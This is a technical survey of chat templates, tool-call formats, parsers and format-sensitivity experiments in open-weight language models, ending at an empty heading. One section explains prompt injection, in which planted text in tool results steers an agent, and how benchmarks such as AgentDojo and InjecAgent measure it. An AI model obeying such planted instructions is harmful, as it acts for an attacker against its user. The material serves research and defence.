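# How prompt and function-call templates affect instruction following in language models

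## How messages and tool definitions become one string of tokens

A chat template is a short program that turns a conversation into the single string of text a language model takes as input. Chat software stores the conversation as a list of messages, each labeled with its sender, and often keeps alongside it a list of tools the model can call, such as a weather service or an email account. The model has no separate input for any of these. According to Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates*, every chat model still only continues a sequence. The template therefore has to write the messages, labels and tool descriptions in a row, with markers between them, and other software has to find any tool calls in the model's output.

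Developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, usually publish a template with the model. Anyone who runs the model can change that template, deliberately or by mistake, for example by adding a line break, writing tool calls in another format, or putting a different marker before the user's message. The model may then respond differently to the same request, which makes it less reliable. This can also be a security problem, because some defences for AI agents (models that act through tools, often over many steps) rely on the template's markers to separate the user's instructions from text from third parties.

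### One request from question to answer

Suppose a user asks for the weather in Casablanca, and the application offers the model one tool, `get_weather`. The application starts with a list of messages. Each message has content and a *role*, which shows who the message comes from. A system message contains the developer's standing instructions, a user message contains the user's question, an assistant message contains what the model wrote, and a tool message contains what a tool returned. In this example, the list has a system message asking for brief answers and a user message asking about the weather.

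The application also supplies a *tool schema*, a description of the tool in JSON Schema, which is a standard notation for structured data. vLLM's *Tool Calling*, a manual page for a widely used program that runs open-weight models, has an example for a tool of this name. With the descriptions reworded, its core looks like this:

```json
{
  "name": "get_weather",
  "description": "Look up what the weather is like somewhere right now",
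  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "location": {"type": "string", "description": "Town or city, with its country"},
      "unit": {"type": "string", "enum": ["celsius", "fahrenheit"]}
    },
    "required": ["location", "unit"]
  }
}
```

A tool definition contains no working code. A developer can also pass in a Python function, as Hugging Face's *Tool use* describes, and the library will derive the schema from it and ignore its implementation. The model receives only the function's name, its arguments with their types, and the descriptions.

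The chat template then turns the messages and tool definitions into one string. Most templates are written in Jinja, a small templating language. The simplest one in Hugging Face's *Writing a chat template* takes a few lines to loop over the messages and print each one's role marker, content and end marker. Templates for tool-using models can run past 100 lines. They can also change the format of the tool schema. Command-R, for example, was trained on tools written as Python function headers, so its template converts the JSON schema into Python function headers. In the weather example in Meta's *Llama 3.1*, the format specification for that model family, the schema stays in JSON but goes inside the user's message, after an instruction to reply with a JSON object and before the question. Meta says that putting it in the system message gives similar results and tells developers to test which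 works better for them. Many templates end by printing the marker that opens an assistant message. Hugging Face warns that without this marker, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

The result is one string, which the *tokenizer* cuts into tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word or a single character. The tokenizer then replaces each token with its id, a number in a fixed vocabulary. In Hugging Face's *Tokenization in Transformers v5* (2025), "Hello world" becomes 9906 and 1917. The model looks up a learned vector for each id and works with vectors rather than characters from then on.

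Developers set aside some vocabulary entries, called *reserved tokens*, for the template's markers. Llama 3.1's include one for the start of the prompt, a pair that encloses the name of a role, one for the end of a turn and one that signals a tool call. Each has its own vector, which is shaped by where the marker appears in training. Giving a model another model's template may therefore require changing the model too. The copying function in Hugging Face's *Chat template utilities* adds the missing tokens to the vocabulary and resizes the model's table of vectors to fit.

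Some markers, though, are made up of ordinary tokens instead of a reserved one. The documentation for Hugging Face's JavaScript version of Jinja shows a short chat in Mistral's format as both text and token ids. The symbols for the start and end of a sequence are single ids, 1 and 2, while the bracketed marker that opens a user's turn is three ordinary ids, 733, 16289 and 28793. The second time this marker appears, it has a space in front of it, and the list has an extra id there, 28705.

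Given the Casablanca prompt, a model that handles tools well writes a *tool call* (or "function call") instead of an answer. A tool call is text that, in this case, names `get_weather` and fills in the arguments. When Hugging Face asks the model Hermes 2 Pro for the temperature in Paris, the model writes a JSON object between an opening and a closing tag, inferring both the country (France) and the unit (Celsius). *Function calling using LLMs* (Prakash, 2025) stresses that the model only describes the call, and that a separate program has to execute it.

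That program needs structured data, but the model has produced raw text, so a *parser* has to convert the text. It searches the output for a call in the syntax of that model family and extracts the name and the arguments. In an example from Hugging Face's *Response Parsing*, GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model, responds to a weather question with its reasoning, several markers and the arguments in one run of text. A set of search patterns then sorts this into a message with one field for the reasoning and another for the call. vLLM lists more than twenty parsers, and whoever starts the server picks one by name. If the parser finds no call, the sensible fallback is to pass the output on as ordinary text, as vLLM's skeleton for new parsers does. The application then receives a chat reply even if the model wrote a call in a syntax the parser does not cover.

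A tool call found in the model's output may still be unusable. In vLLM's "auto" mode, where the model may or may not call a tool, vLLM does not constrain the model's output, so the arguments may break the schema. If a developer forces a call instead, vLLM restricts the output to what the schema permits. This guarantees a call that parses but, in the words of vLLM's documentation, "not a high-quality one".

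If nothing has gone wrong, the application runs `get_weather` and gets a result such as "22 degrees, clear". It adds two messages to the list, an assistant message that records the call and a tool message with the result, and runs the template over the whole list again. The model continues the new string by answering that it is 22 degrees and clear in Casablanca. Mismatches are still possible at this stage because OpenAI's interface stores the arguments of a past call as a JSON string, whereas Hugging Face's library expects a structured object. Hugging Face warns that mixing them up may cause errors or strange model behaviour.

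### Why the layout matters, and what can vary

Language models learn which marker indicates which role during post-training, when developers take a model that can continue text in general and train it further on conversations. Nothing in the model's design sets these pairings beforehand. Developers typically format all the conversations with one template, so other layouts are rare in training and are unfamiliar input to the model.

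Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B come from the same base model but use different role markers. Hugging Face warns that with the wrong markers, they would have "drastically worse performance". Its guide *Advanced Usage and Customizing Your Chat Templates* says a template should exactly match the format used in training, and its advice on writing templates extends this to whitespace.

None of these warnings comes with a measurement, and a model may still be able to use an unfamiliar format. Meta lets developers define their own tool-call syntax in the system message, with one example, and its documentation shows Llama 3.1 replying in that syntax. Finding out how much a given change worsens a model's performance takes an experiment, and it helps to be clear about which of three things the experiment changes.

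A template's text can change in its markers, the spacing between them, and the syntax it uses for tools and calls. Some of these changes are easy to make without noticing. For example, Jinja prints the whitespace around its own commands unless the template's author adds a hyphen to suppress it.

The same text can produce different token ids depending on how it is tokenized. A template normally includes the reserved token that opens a sequence, and some tokenizers also add it. A developer who applies the template first and tokenizes the string later can therefore end up with the token twice, which Hugging Face says hurts performance. Tokenizer settings can also determine whether a marker becomes one reserved id or several ordinary ones.

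The wording inside the messages can also change. "What's the weather in Casablanca?" and "Tell me how the weather is in Casablanca" make the same request, and there are many ways to describe what `get_weather` does.

These changes are not fully separable. Changing the template text nearly always changes the token ids too, so if a study replaces a reserved marker with plain characters, its result alone cannot show which change mattered.

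*Instruction-following robustness* is stable behaviour when the request stays the same and one of these things changes. In the Casablanca case, the model would still call `get_weather` with Casablanca as the location and follow the system message's instruction to be brief. A robust model can still perform badly, for example by never calling a tool under any template. Models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same string can produce a call on one run and none on the next. A difference between two formats therefore means little unless it exceeds this variation.

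### Prompt injection and how benchmarks score it

The weather report went into the same string as the user's question. If someone who controls the weather service adds a sentence telling the model to do something else, the model receives that sentence as tokens like any others. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues point out in *AgentDojo* (2024) that language models operate directly on text and lack a formal way to distinguish instructions from data.

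*Prompt injection* exploits this. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov et al., 2025) defines it as an attempt to make a model in use treat attacker-controlled data as an instruction. The paper assumes that the attacker knows the chat template and can edit data such as web pages, emails and tool results, but cannot change the trusted messages, reassign roles or tamper with the software that assembles the string. It also assumes that the user is honest, and treats malicious users as a separate problem that includes jailbreaking. Under these assumptions, the planted text stays inside the message that the template has marked as data, although it may imitate a new message. The marking helps only if the model gives it some weight, which depends on the model's training as much as on the template.

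Researchers score agents on *attack success rate* (ASR) and *utility*. ASR is the share of attacked runs in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal, whether or not it also finishes the user's task. Utility is the share of legitimate tasks the agent completes, commonly measured both with and without attacks. ASR is misleading on its own because an agent that does nothing scores zero. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, and suggested that weaker ones often fail at the attacker's task even after the injection has worked.

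Much of the evidence on agents comes from two benchmarks. One of them, AgentDojo, gives an agent 97 user tasks in simulated office, Slack, travel and banking environments, where it has to choose and chain its own tool calls. Code then checks whether the user's goal was met and whether the attacker's was. The first version paired user tasks with attacker goals to make 629 attacked cases. The current version has 949 because the office environment went from 6 attacker goals to 14, the number in UK AISI's *AgentDojo*, which is the version in the British AI Security Institute's collection of tests.

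*InjecAgent* (2024) has a simpler design. Zhan, Liang and colleagues crossed 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to get 1,054 cases. In each case, they assume the agent has already made the right first call and received a result containing the attack. They judge only the agent's next action, plus one further step when the attacker wants private data sent out.

The single step isolates the moment when the model reads the planted text, but it leaves out the agent's planning, an omission that Debenedetti and colleagues criticise. In either benchmark, an attack succeeds only if software can recognise the harmful tool call in the model's output. Zhan and colleagues calculated two attack success rates because some of their agents often strayed from the required format, repeated the first call or wrote nothing of substance. "ASR-valid" excludes such outputs, and "ASR-all" includes them.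 The difference matters when comparing templates, because a format that garbles a model's tool calls will lower ASR-all, and probably utility too, without making the model any more resistant to the attack.

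## How open-weight models specify their tool-calling formats

Open-weight models have no common standard for writing a tool call. Developers can usually give the same JSON schema for `get_weather` to any model, but the call a model writes to get the weather in Casablanca looks different in nearly every model family and can change between releases of the same family. In the examples below, ‹ and › replace the angle brackets of tags, and words in capitals describe a marker instead of reproducing it.

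### The same call in each format

Llama 3.1's JSON format is the simplest. The model's whole output is one object:

```
{"name": "get_weather", "parameters": {"city": "Casablanca"}}
```

No marker announces the call, so the parser has to recognise it from its content. The custom syntax that Meta uses as its example puts the tool's name in a tag and only the arguments in JSON:

```
‹function=get_weather›{"city": "Casablanca"}‹/function›
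```

The example call in Meta's prompt contains placeholder values, which a model may copy. In Meta's own demonstration, a music tool's schema declares the number of songs as an integer, but the model writes a syntactically correct call that gives the number as the string `"5"`.

Llama 3.1 has a third syntax for its two built-in tools, web search and Wolfram Alpha. The model writes a reserved token and then a Python-like method call. The prompt determines which of the three syntaxes the model uses. If the system message contains a line that switches on a code environment, the model ends its call with an end-of-message token instead of the usual end-of-turn token.

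Nous Research's Hermes models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and many Qwen3 models also write JSON, but they enclose it in a pair of `tool_call` tags and use the key "arguments" where Llama has "parameters":

```
‹CALL OPENS›
{"name": "get_weather", "arguments": {"city": "Casablanca"}}
‹CALL CLOSES›
```

The *Tool Use* section of the manual for LM Studio, a desktop program for running models, shows the text that the Qwen2.5 template adds to the system message. The template lists the tool schemas between two tags and then gives the call syntax, so the format appears in the model's prompt as well as in training.

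Mistral's models put their calls in a JSON list after an opening marker:

```
‹CALLS OPEN›[{"name": "get_weather", "arguments": {"city": "Casablanca"}}]
```

Mistral releases some models with two versions of the tool-calling format, one for its own tokenizer library and one for Hugging Face's. According to vLLM, the Hugging Face template raises an error unless each call id, the label that links a result to its call, has exactly nine digits. vLLM generates longer ids, so it supplies an altered template that works with them if they are cut to their last nine digits.

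Llama 3.2 introduced a Python-style list, and vLLM recommends the same style for Llama 4:

```
[get_weather(city='Casablanca')]
```

A call for a second city becomes a second item in the list. Llama 3.2 writes no token before or after the list, and vLLM's parser for this style cannot handle an output that mixes ordinary text with calls. Olmo 3 uses similar syntax but encloses the calls in tags and puts each on its own line. Its parser accepts both Python's `True` and JSON's `true`.

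Newer coding models tend to give every argument its own element, in the manner of XML. Qwen3-Coder and Qwen3.5 write:

```
‹CALL OPENS›
‹function=get_weather›
‹parameter=city›
Casablanca
‹/parameter›
‹/function›
‹CALL CLOSES›
```

This is longer than JSON for a single city, but it helps when the argument is a whole source file. Inside a JSON string, every quotation mark and line break needs a backslash, and one mistake makes the object unreadable. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* cites avoiding these errors as the advantage of DeepSeek's XML-based format, because models often make them when writing nested quotations.

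Plain elements have a drawback of their own, since the text `5` between two tags could be a number or a string. DeepSeek V4 resolves this with a flag on each argument:

```
‹DSML tool_calls›
‹DSML invoke name="get_weather"›
‹DSML parameter name="city" string="true"›Casablanca‹/DSML parameter›
‹/DSML invoke›
‹/DSML tool_calls›
```

Here, "DSML" represents a reserved token that appears inside every tag. If the flag is true, the software uses the value as is. Otherwise, it parses the value as JSON.

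Muse Glimmer, a model that Meta released in October 2026 for running agents on consumer hardware, has no such flag. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) specifies that the model writes strings and simple values as they are, and lists and objects in JSON, so the parser would need the tool's schema to tell the number 5 from the string "5". Each call also begins with a routing header that names the tool. The same kind of header directs the model's private reasoning to itself and its final answer to the user. The system message ends with a list of valid recipients, and the model must not write to any other.

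Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 goes back to a JSON object for the arguments but surrounds it with five markers. *tool_call_guidance.md*, a guide to the format, explains that one pair encloses the whole section of calls, another encloses each call, and the fifth separates the call's id from its arguments:

```
‹SECTION OPENS›‹CALL OPENS›functions.get_weather:0‹ARGUMENTS FOLLOW›
{"city": "Casablanca"}‹CALL CLOSES›‹SECTION CLOSES›
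```

The output has no separate field for the tool's name, so the parser has to extract it from the id. Errors in the id therefore matter more than in most formats. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a parser that was too strict about these errors.

Moonshot AI replaced this syntax in Kimi K3, released in 2026. As vLLM's *kimi k3 tool parser* documents, three reserved tokens now do the work of angle brackets, and each argument carries its type:

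```
‹OPEN›tools‹SEPARATOR›
‹OPEN›call tool="get_weather" index="1"‹SEPARATOR›
‹OPEN›argument key="city" type="string"‹SEPARATOR›Casablanca‹CLOSE›argument‹SEPARATOR›
‹CLOSE›call‹SEPARATOR›
‹CLOSE›tools‹SEPARATOR›
```

OpenAI's gpt-oss models use a format called Harmony, in which a tool call is a message addressed to the tool:

```
‹CHANNEL›commentary to=functions.get_weather ‹DATA TYPE›json
‹CONTENT STARTS›{"city": "Casablanca"}‹CALL ENDS›
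```

Harmony, the format for OpenAI's gpt-oss models, uses channels to label the purpose of a message, with one for private reasoning, one mainly for tool calls and one for the final answer. OpenAI notes that the recipient may appear in either of two parts of the header and that the data type is optional, so software that reads the output has to accept several variants. Unusually, the developer message lists tools as type definitions resembling TypeScript, a programming language, instead of JSON. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss will not work correctly without Harmony and says that following the tool syntax closely makes calls more accurate.

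### How the formats compare

The table compares the formats on five points and lists the main options for each. It includes Apertus 1.5, an open model from October 2026, because of how it returns results.

| Point | Option | Formats |
|---|---|---|
| Place of tool schemas | User's turn | Llama 3.1 JSON (the system turn also works) |
| | System turn | Llama 3.1 function tag, Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Muse Glimmer |
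| | Developer turn | gpt-oss, Apertus 1.5 |
| Sign of a call | None | Llama 3.1 JSON, Llama 3.2 list |
| | Tag or marker | Llama 3.1 function tag, Hermes, Qwen, Mistral, DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2, Kimi K3 |
| | Recipient in the header | gpt-oss, Muse Glimmer (which adds tags) |
| Arguments | One JSON object | Llama 3.1, Hermes, Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Mistral, Kimi K2, gpt-oss |
| | Python arguments | Llama 3.2, Llama 4, Olmo 3 |
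| | One element each | Qwen3-Coder, Qwen3.5, DeepSeek V4, Kimi K3, Muse Glimmer |
| Return of results | Message with its own role | Llama 3.1, gpt-oss |
| | Text between tags or other delimiters | Qwen3, Muse Glimmer |
| | Text between reserved tokens | Apertus 1.5 |
| Markers of a call | Reserved tokens | gpt-oss, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 (one inside each tag) |
| | Ordinary text | Llama 3.1 function tag |

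Of these points, how a format returns results matters most for prompt injection, because it determines how the model can tell third-party text from the user's. Llama 3.1 gives results a role named `ipython`. Harmony uses the tool's name as the role, and OpenAI ranks tool messages last in the order of authority that gpt-oss applies when instructions conflict. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) puts each result between two reserved tokens and excludes results from the training objective, so the model learns to read them but not to write them.

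A tag that looks like ordinary text may be a reserved token with its own entry in the vocabulary, and only the tokenizer's files show whether it is. According to vLLM's *kimi k3*, Kimi K3's software tokenizes the conversation piece by piece, so that the template's markers receive their reserved ids while anything from a user or a tool stays ordinary text. A tool result that contains a marker's characters therefore does not produce the marker's id.

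The separation is weaker in the other direction. vLLM's parser for Kimi K3 works on text, and string arguments appear in that text unescaped. If an argument contains the characters of a closing marker, the parser cannot distinguish them from the real end of the argument. vLLM lists this as a known limitation.

### What the serving software adds

Serving software needs many parsers because models use so many formats. The index on vLLM's *kimi_k2_tool_parser* code reference page lists 55 parser modules, including separate ones for DeepSeek V3, V3.1, V3.2, V4 and V4.1. vLLM's *deepseekv4 tool parser* reuses the V3.2 grammar for the call itself and changes only the name of the outer tag, from `function_calls` to `tool_calls`. A server using the V3.2 parser would look for the wrong tag and could miss a valid V4 call.

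A parser may also support only some of a model's tool-calling formats. vLLM's JSON parser for Llama does not support the function tag or the built-in tools, although Meta documents both. A developer who prefers the function tag has to write a parser, and Together AI's *Llama 3.1 Native FC* includes an example. It uses a search pattern to find the tool's name and the text between the tags, then reads the arguments with a JSON library. If the JSON is malformed, the function returns nothing.

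Other parsers deliberately accept more than one format. The parser for Salesforce's xLAM models accepts a JSON list on its own, after the model's reasoning, in a code block, or with either of two kinds of marker. A tolerant parser makes a model look more reliable because it can accept a formatting error that a stricter parser would count as a failed call.

*Arctic-SWE* (2026) examines this problem in Qwen3.5's format. The researchers wrote 13 malformed outputs, each with one fault in an otherwise valid call to run a shell command. They ran these outputs through four frameworks for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the outcomes of its own actions, and through the parsers of vLLM and SGLang, another serving program. The frameworks handled format differently. An older version of one framework repaired a missing end-of-reasoning tag. Another, SkyRL, used no tool parser in its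 example and instead extracted a block of shell code from the text. SkyRL also passed each output through the chat template again before training on it, which rewrote faults in the reasoning section, so the model learned from a tidier version of its output.

Serving software often replaces the model's official template as well as supplying the parser. vLLM ships altered versions of the official templates for Llama 3.1, Mistral and some of IBM's Granite models. It also recommends its own template for Apertus, because that template fixes several incompatibilities with OpenAI's interface. Two people who run the same model on different serving software may therefore send it different strings for the same request, even if neither has edited the template.

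#### Generic fallbacks

Some programs have a fallback for models whose format they do not recognise. NVIDIA's *Tool Call Parsing (Dynamo)*, from the manual of another serving system, lists a default parser that looks for JSON without start or end markers. For production, NVIDIA advises using a parser made for the model.

LM Studio also changes the prompt. If a model's template has no support for tools, or LM Studio does not support the model's format, it uses its own system prompt, which describes the tools, gives a generic syntax with bracketed markers in ordinary text, and shows a few example calls. LM Studio can then parse any call that follows the syntax exactly, though it warns that results vary by model. Models generally do better with native support, which means that LM Studio recognises their own tool format.

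When a template has no tool role, LM Studio converts tool messages into user messages. This fallback weakens security. A weather report, for example, arrives in the same role as the user's question, so a defence that relies on the model treating the tool role as untrusted no longer works.

#### Constrained decoding

*Grammar-constrained decoding* prevents malformed calls during generation. At each step, a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The serving software works out which tokens could continue a valid output under a given grammar and restricts the model to those. After an opening brace and the key `"city"`, for instance, a JSON grammar allows a colon but not a full stop. vLLM has to compile a schema into such a grammar before first using it, which can delay the first request by several seconds.

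vLLM can constrain both forced calls and calls in "auto" mode, but in "auto" mode only if the parser supports this and the developer marks at least one tool as strict. For best compatibility, a strict schema should forbid extra properties, list every field as required, and allow optional fields to be null.

The grammar has to match the model's own syntax. A generic JSON grammar would prevent Kimi K3 from writing its markers, so vLLM has a separate grammar for that model, built from a "structural tag". If the operator turns off strict tool calling, vLLM rejects any request that requires Kimi K3 to call a particular tool, because it can't force the call without the grammar.

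Constraining the output to valid calls can hide the effects of a template change, because any damage may appear only in the choice of tool or the values of the arguments. The vLLM project therefore recommends also describing the expected format in the prompt, so that the model is already likely to produce the format the grammar enforces.

#### Templates in Python

Two of the main 2026 releases have moved away from Jinja templates. DeepSeek V4 Flash comes with test cases and Python scripts that turn messages into the model's input string and parse its output. Kimi K3 also defines its format in Python code. This code doesn't work with programs that expect a Jinja template, such as llama.cpp, which is widely used to run models on personal computers.

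A discussion on Moonshot AI's page for Kimi K3 shows how hard it is to copy a format exactly. A volunteer posted a Jinja version of the format within hours of the release, but another contributor found that its output differed from the official output whenever a conversation declared tools. The second contributor then wrote a new version and tested it on 24,000 random conversations, and its output matched the official code's byte for byte in all of them.

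One known gap remained in handling past calls whose arguments arrive as a JSON string, the format OpenAI's interface uses. The official code parses that string and writes out the arguments one by one, but Jinja templates in Hugging Face's library cannot parse JSON.

The new version then failed in llama.cpp whenever a tool result followed a call, because the template had a variable named `items` that clashed with a built-in function of llama.cpp's template engine. Renaming the variable fixed the problem. The contributor also found that Kimi K3's official code drops any message with the role "developer" without raising an error, so an application that puts its instructions there would lose them.

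### Training on several formats

Some developers try to make their models less dependent on one format. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes an open model family whose developers varied the format during mid-training, a stage between general pre-training and post-training. They wrote tool definitions in JSON, XML or Markdown, and calls in JSON, XML or XML with types, for a total of nine combinations. XML and Markdown each accounted for 40% of the definitions, and plain XML accounted for half of the calls. They wanted the model to learn what a tool does and when to choose it, without overfitting to one syntax.

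For use after training, the developers made Markdown the default format for tool definitions because it took about 18.5% fewer tokens than JSON on their data. That figure doesn't measure how much the varied training improved robustness.

Supporting several formats also created more opportunities for errors. Early versions of the software that generated the compact definitions left out or distorted parts of the JSON schemas, such as fields defined by reference to another part of the schema. Because the definitions in the prompt were wrong, the resulting records sometimes showed the model supplying `date_of_birth` when the tool required `dob`, so the tool rejected the call and the model had to try again. Someone who saw only the failed calls might have blamed the model for an error in the prompt.

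Meta applied the same idea to tool results in Muse Glimmer. During training, results appeared in XML tags, in Markdown code blocks, between brackets, arrows, pipes or hash signs, and after the word "Observation:", a convention from earlier agent software. *Muse Glimmer 30B* says the variety was meant to make the model robust across deployments. This is useful for a model that people run inside many agent programs, which present results differently.

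Meta's training data for agents also labels results explicitly. A security notice precedes each external result, and a pair of text markers with a matching id enclose the result and label it as untrusted. Muse Glimmer thus has several cues for recognising third-party text, whereas Apertus 1.5 has one fixed pair of reserved tokens. Several cues could help when a deployment gets one wrong, but they could also make the boundary easier to imitate, because ordinary text can then mark where a result ends. Finding out which effect is larger would require an experiment that varies the wrapper while keeping the model and the attack fixed.

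Other developers prefer uniform training data. *ACLArena* (2026), a study of agents trained in several stages, converts every dataset to the Qwen3 format and discards calls it cannot parse. It argues that using several syntaxes for one operation fragments what the model learns and hinders transfer between tasks, which is nearly the opposite of the reasoning behind K2-Horizon. The two projects also have different needs, since a research team that controls its own software can keep to one format, while the developer of a public model has to expect that other people's servers will handle some details incorrectly.

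## Controlled experiments on separators and wording

Researchers studied how formatting affects answers to ordinary test questions before they studied how it affects tool calls. In a typical experiment, they give the model a few solved examples and a new question, and vary only the layout or wording. Early studies found that such changes could greatly alter a model's accuracy, although part of the effect came from how the studies scored the answers. Wording can also affect whether a model calls its tools, and in some tasks this matters more than any direct effect on the answer.

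### The spread across equivalent formats

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, introduced a measure that later studies adopted. To compare plausible formats with the same meaning, they wrote a grammar that generates them. Each format consists of fields such as `Passage: ‹text›`, which have a descriptor ("Passage"), a separator (here a colon and a space) and a slot for the data. Another string, such as a line break or two vertical bars, joins the fields. For lists of answer options, the grammar also covers the numbering style and the brackets around each number or letter.

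Two formats are equivalent if they have the same structure and the same descriptors, apart from capitalization. `Passage: ‹text›` and `PASSAGE - ‹text›` are equivalent, but changing "Passage" to "Extract" produces a different format. The *spread* is the accuracy under the best format minus the accuracy under the worst, with the model, the task and the examples held fixed.

Sclar and colleagues sampled ten formats for each of 53 tasks and tested models from the Llama 2 and Falcon families. The median gap in accuracy between the best and worst formats was 7.5 percentage points, but several tasks had gaps of more than 70. Larger models, more examples and instruction tuning did not eliminate these gaps. In one task, sorting passages into four types of stereotype, accuracy rose from 4.3% to 82.6% when spaces replaced the colons after "passage" and "answer". Random guessing among four labels would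 score about 25%, so the colons must have pushed the model towards wrong labels instead of just making its answers noisier.

No format suited every model, so changing the format could change which model scored higher. When either Llama-2-13B or Llama-2-70B led the other by at least two points under one format, there was a 14% chance that the other model led by at least two points under another format. In 76% of these reversals, both differences were statistically significant. Developers also could not reliably find a good format by making small improvements. Over two successive changes to a format, accuracy rose both times or fell both times in about a third of cases, as expected by chance.

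Testing every format on every question takes many model runs, so the paper introduces a search algorithm, FormatSpread. It spends half of a fixed number of runs searching for the best format and half for the worst, testing the likeliest candidates on more questions. With 320 formats per task, it found a median spread of 6.4 points for GPT-3.5 and 17.1 points for Llama-2-70B, though the two models' answers were scored by different methods. These figures are also not directly comparable with those from ten formats, because the spread tends to grow with the number of formats tested.

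*POSIX* (2024) proposed another index of prompt sensitivity and noted that developers often release models without publishing a sensitivity analysis. Later experiments extended this work to newer models with chat templates and challenged how earlier studies measured accuracy.

### One character between examples

In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied only the character between solved examples in a prompt, a smaller change than most of those in the grammar. They put several examples and a question in the user's message and applied each model's chat template. They tried 30 separators, including a line break, a comma and a hash sign.

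On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, the spread between the worst separator and the best was 18.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B. The paper's abstract gives the effect as ±23%, but these figures are the full distance from worst to best, not 23 points in each direction. The effect depended heavily on the test. Qwen2.5-7B had a spread of only 1.8 points on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. Llama-3.1-70B had a spread of 2.6 points on ARC-Challenge but 40 points on CommonsenseQA, so larger models were not consistently less sensitive to the separator.

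In Su and colleagues' full MMLU scores, the choice of separator affects which model leads, even when the three smaller models all use the same one. Qwen2.5-7B leads with 25 of the 30 separators, including the comma, and Gemma-2-9B leads with the other five, including the line break. Llama-3.1-8B can come first only if the models get different separators, which a careful evaluator would avoid. The scores therefore support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that changing the separator can put any model in the lead.

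GPT-4o had an even larger spread of 45.6 points, mostly because of two separators. It scored 33% with a question mark and 49% with a colon, while 27 of the other 28 separators gave scores between 65% and 79%. The researchers scored GPT-4o by using search patterns to extract a letter from each written answer, after an earlier pattern had failed to do this correctly. Some of the low scores could therefore reflect extraction errors rather than wrong answers.

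To explain the effect, Su and colleagues used a simpler task in which the model has to find a key in a list and return the value next to it. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the separator. They then compared a line break with a space using feature ablation, which estimates how much each part of the input contributes to the output. With the line break, the correct key's score relative to the other keys was 25% higher. They take this as evidence that a good separator directs the model's attention to the relevant part of the prompt. The explanation is plausible, but they tested it only on this lookup task and in one model. In MMLU, the examples mainly demonstrate the answer format and do not contain the answer, so separators could affect accuracy there through a different mechanism.

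They propose naming the separator in the prompt by adding a line that describes the following multiple-choice questions as "separated by" that character. This raised average accuracy for all three models they tested, by as much as 14.2 points on MMLU (for Qwen2.5-7B) and 27.9 on CommonsenseQA (for Llama-3.1-8B). On CommonsenseQA, the new line also introduced what followed as multiple-choice questions with answers, which may account for some of the gain.

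Naming the separator raised the average but did not always reduce the spread. On MMLU, it cut Qwen2.5-7B's spread to 15.7 points but barely changed the spreads of the two Llama models. On CommonsenseQA, it cut Llama-3.1-70B's spread from 40 points to 18 but raised Llama-3.1-8B's from 29 to 46. A developer who can choose the separator may do better to use a line break or an exclamation mark, the two that worked best overall.

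Su and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on conversations with randomly chosen separators and found no consistent improvement. The comparison model, fine-tuned on the same data without random separators, already had little sensitivity to the choice of separator, and its MMLU score stayed between 57.0% and 58.1% with all 30. They give no scores for the model before fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether training made it stable, but even a small model can evidently avoid large differences in score between separators.

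### How much of the spread comes from scoring

*PROMPTPRISM* (Jeoung, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found no significant effect from changing the separator between the main parts of a prompt, such as the instruction, the examples and the question. It tested five separators on one text-generation task with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.2 3B. This is weak evidence that separators do not matter, because the experiment used only ten data items, each with five versions of the prompt, and could easily have missed a real effect. Llama's score still fell from 47.2 with a double line break to 33.5 with a tab. Moving parts of the prompt did have a significant effect, and Claude's score fell from 56.5 to 13.5 when the question moved to the middle.

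Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) raise a more serious challenge in *Flaw or Artifact?*, arguing that much of the reported sensitivity comes from scoring methods that mark correct answers as wrong. A common method for multiple-choice questions compares the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, ignoring what it would actually write. This works poorly if the prompt asks for a reply that doesn't begin with the answer. One of their templates tells the model to begin with "I have chosen option", so the letter is an unlikely first word even when the model knows the answer.

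Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 templates for each. They scored the answers by the usual automatic methods and also had another language model judge whether each written answer matched the correct one. For Gemma-2-9B on ARC-Challenge, accuracy under the probability method ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points, compared with 0.5 points under the judge. Model rankings were also more stable with the judge. Among four open models, the average rank correlation between templates (1 means the same order) rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

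Better scoring rules can achieve much the same stability without a judge. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the automatic scorer already recognised different ways of writing the same expression, and the rank correlation was 0.96 with either the scorer or the judge. Older models gave similar results. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, using the judge cut the standard deviation from 14.1 points to 1.8, so the stability does not seem to be a recent improvement in the models.

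An earlier experiment by Sclar and colleagues showed a sign of this problem. A single formatting change altered accuracy by at least five points in 24% of cases when they compared the start of the output with the expected answer, but in only 11% when they compared the probabilities of the valid answers. The probability method was more stable in this experiment, so neither method is always the less stable one.

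The objection probably also applies to the single-character study. Su and colleagues scored GPT-4o from its written answers because its interface gave no access to probabilities, which implies that they used probabilities for the open models. In their setup, Gemma-2-9B averaged 61% on ARC-Challenge and Llama-3.1-8B averaged 44%. When a judge scored the answers, the same models averaged 90% and 83% on that benchmark. The prompts also differed, so scoring may not explain the whole gap, but the lower figures clearly understate what the models can do. None of these studies tested the objection directly by rescoring the separator experiment with a judge.

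Answers remain somewhat sensitive to the template even with better scoring. Human annotators checked a sample of answers and found that 73% of questions had the same result, right or wrong, under all 12 templates. For the rest, at least one template changed the result, though these changes largely cancelled out in the average. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the rank correlation among the four open models was still only 0.50 when the judge scored the answers.

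For tool calls, lenient scoring can also hide a real failure, because a parser may reject a call that a judge would accept.

### Paraphrased requests for tool calls

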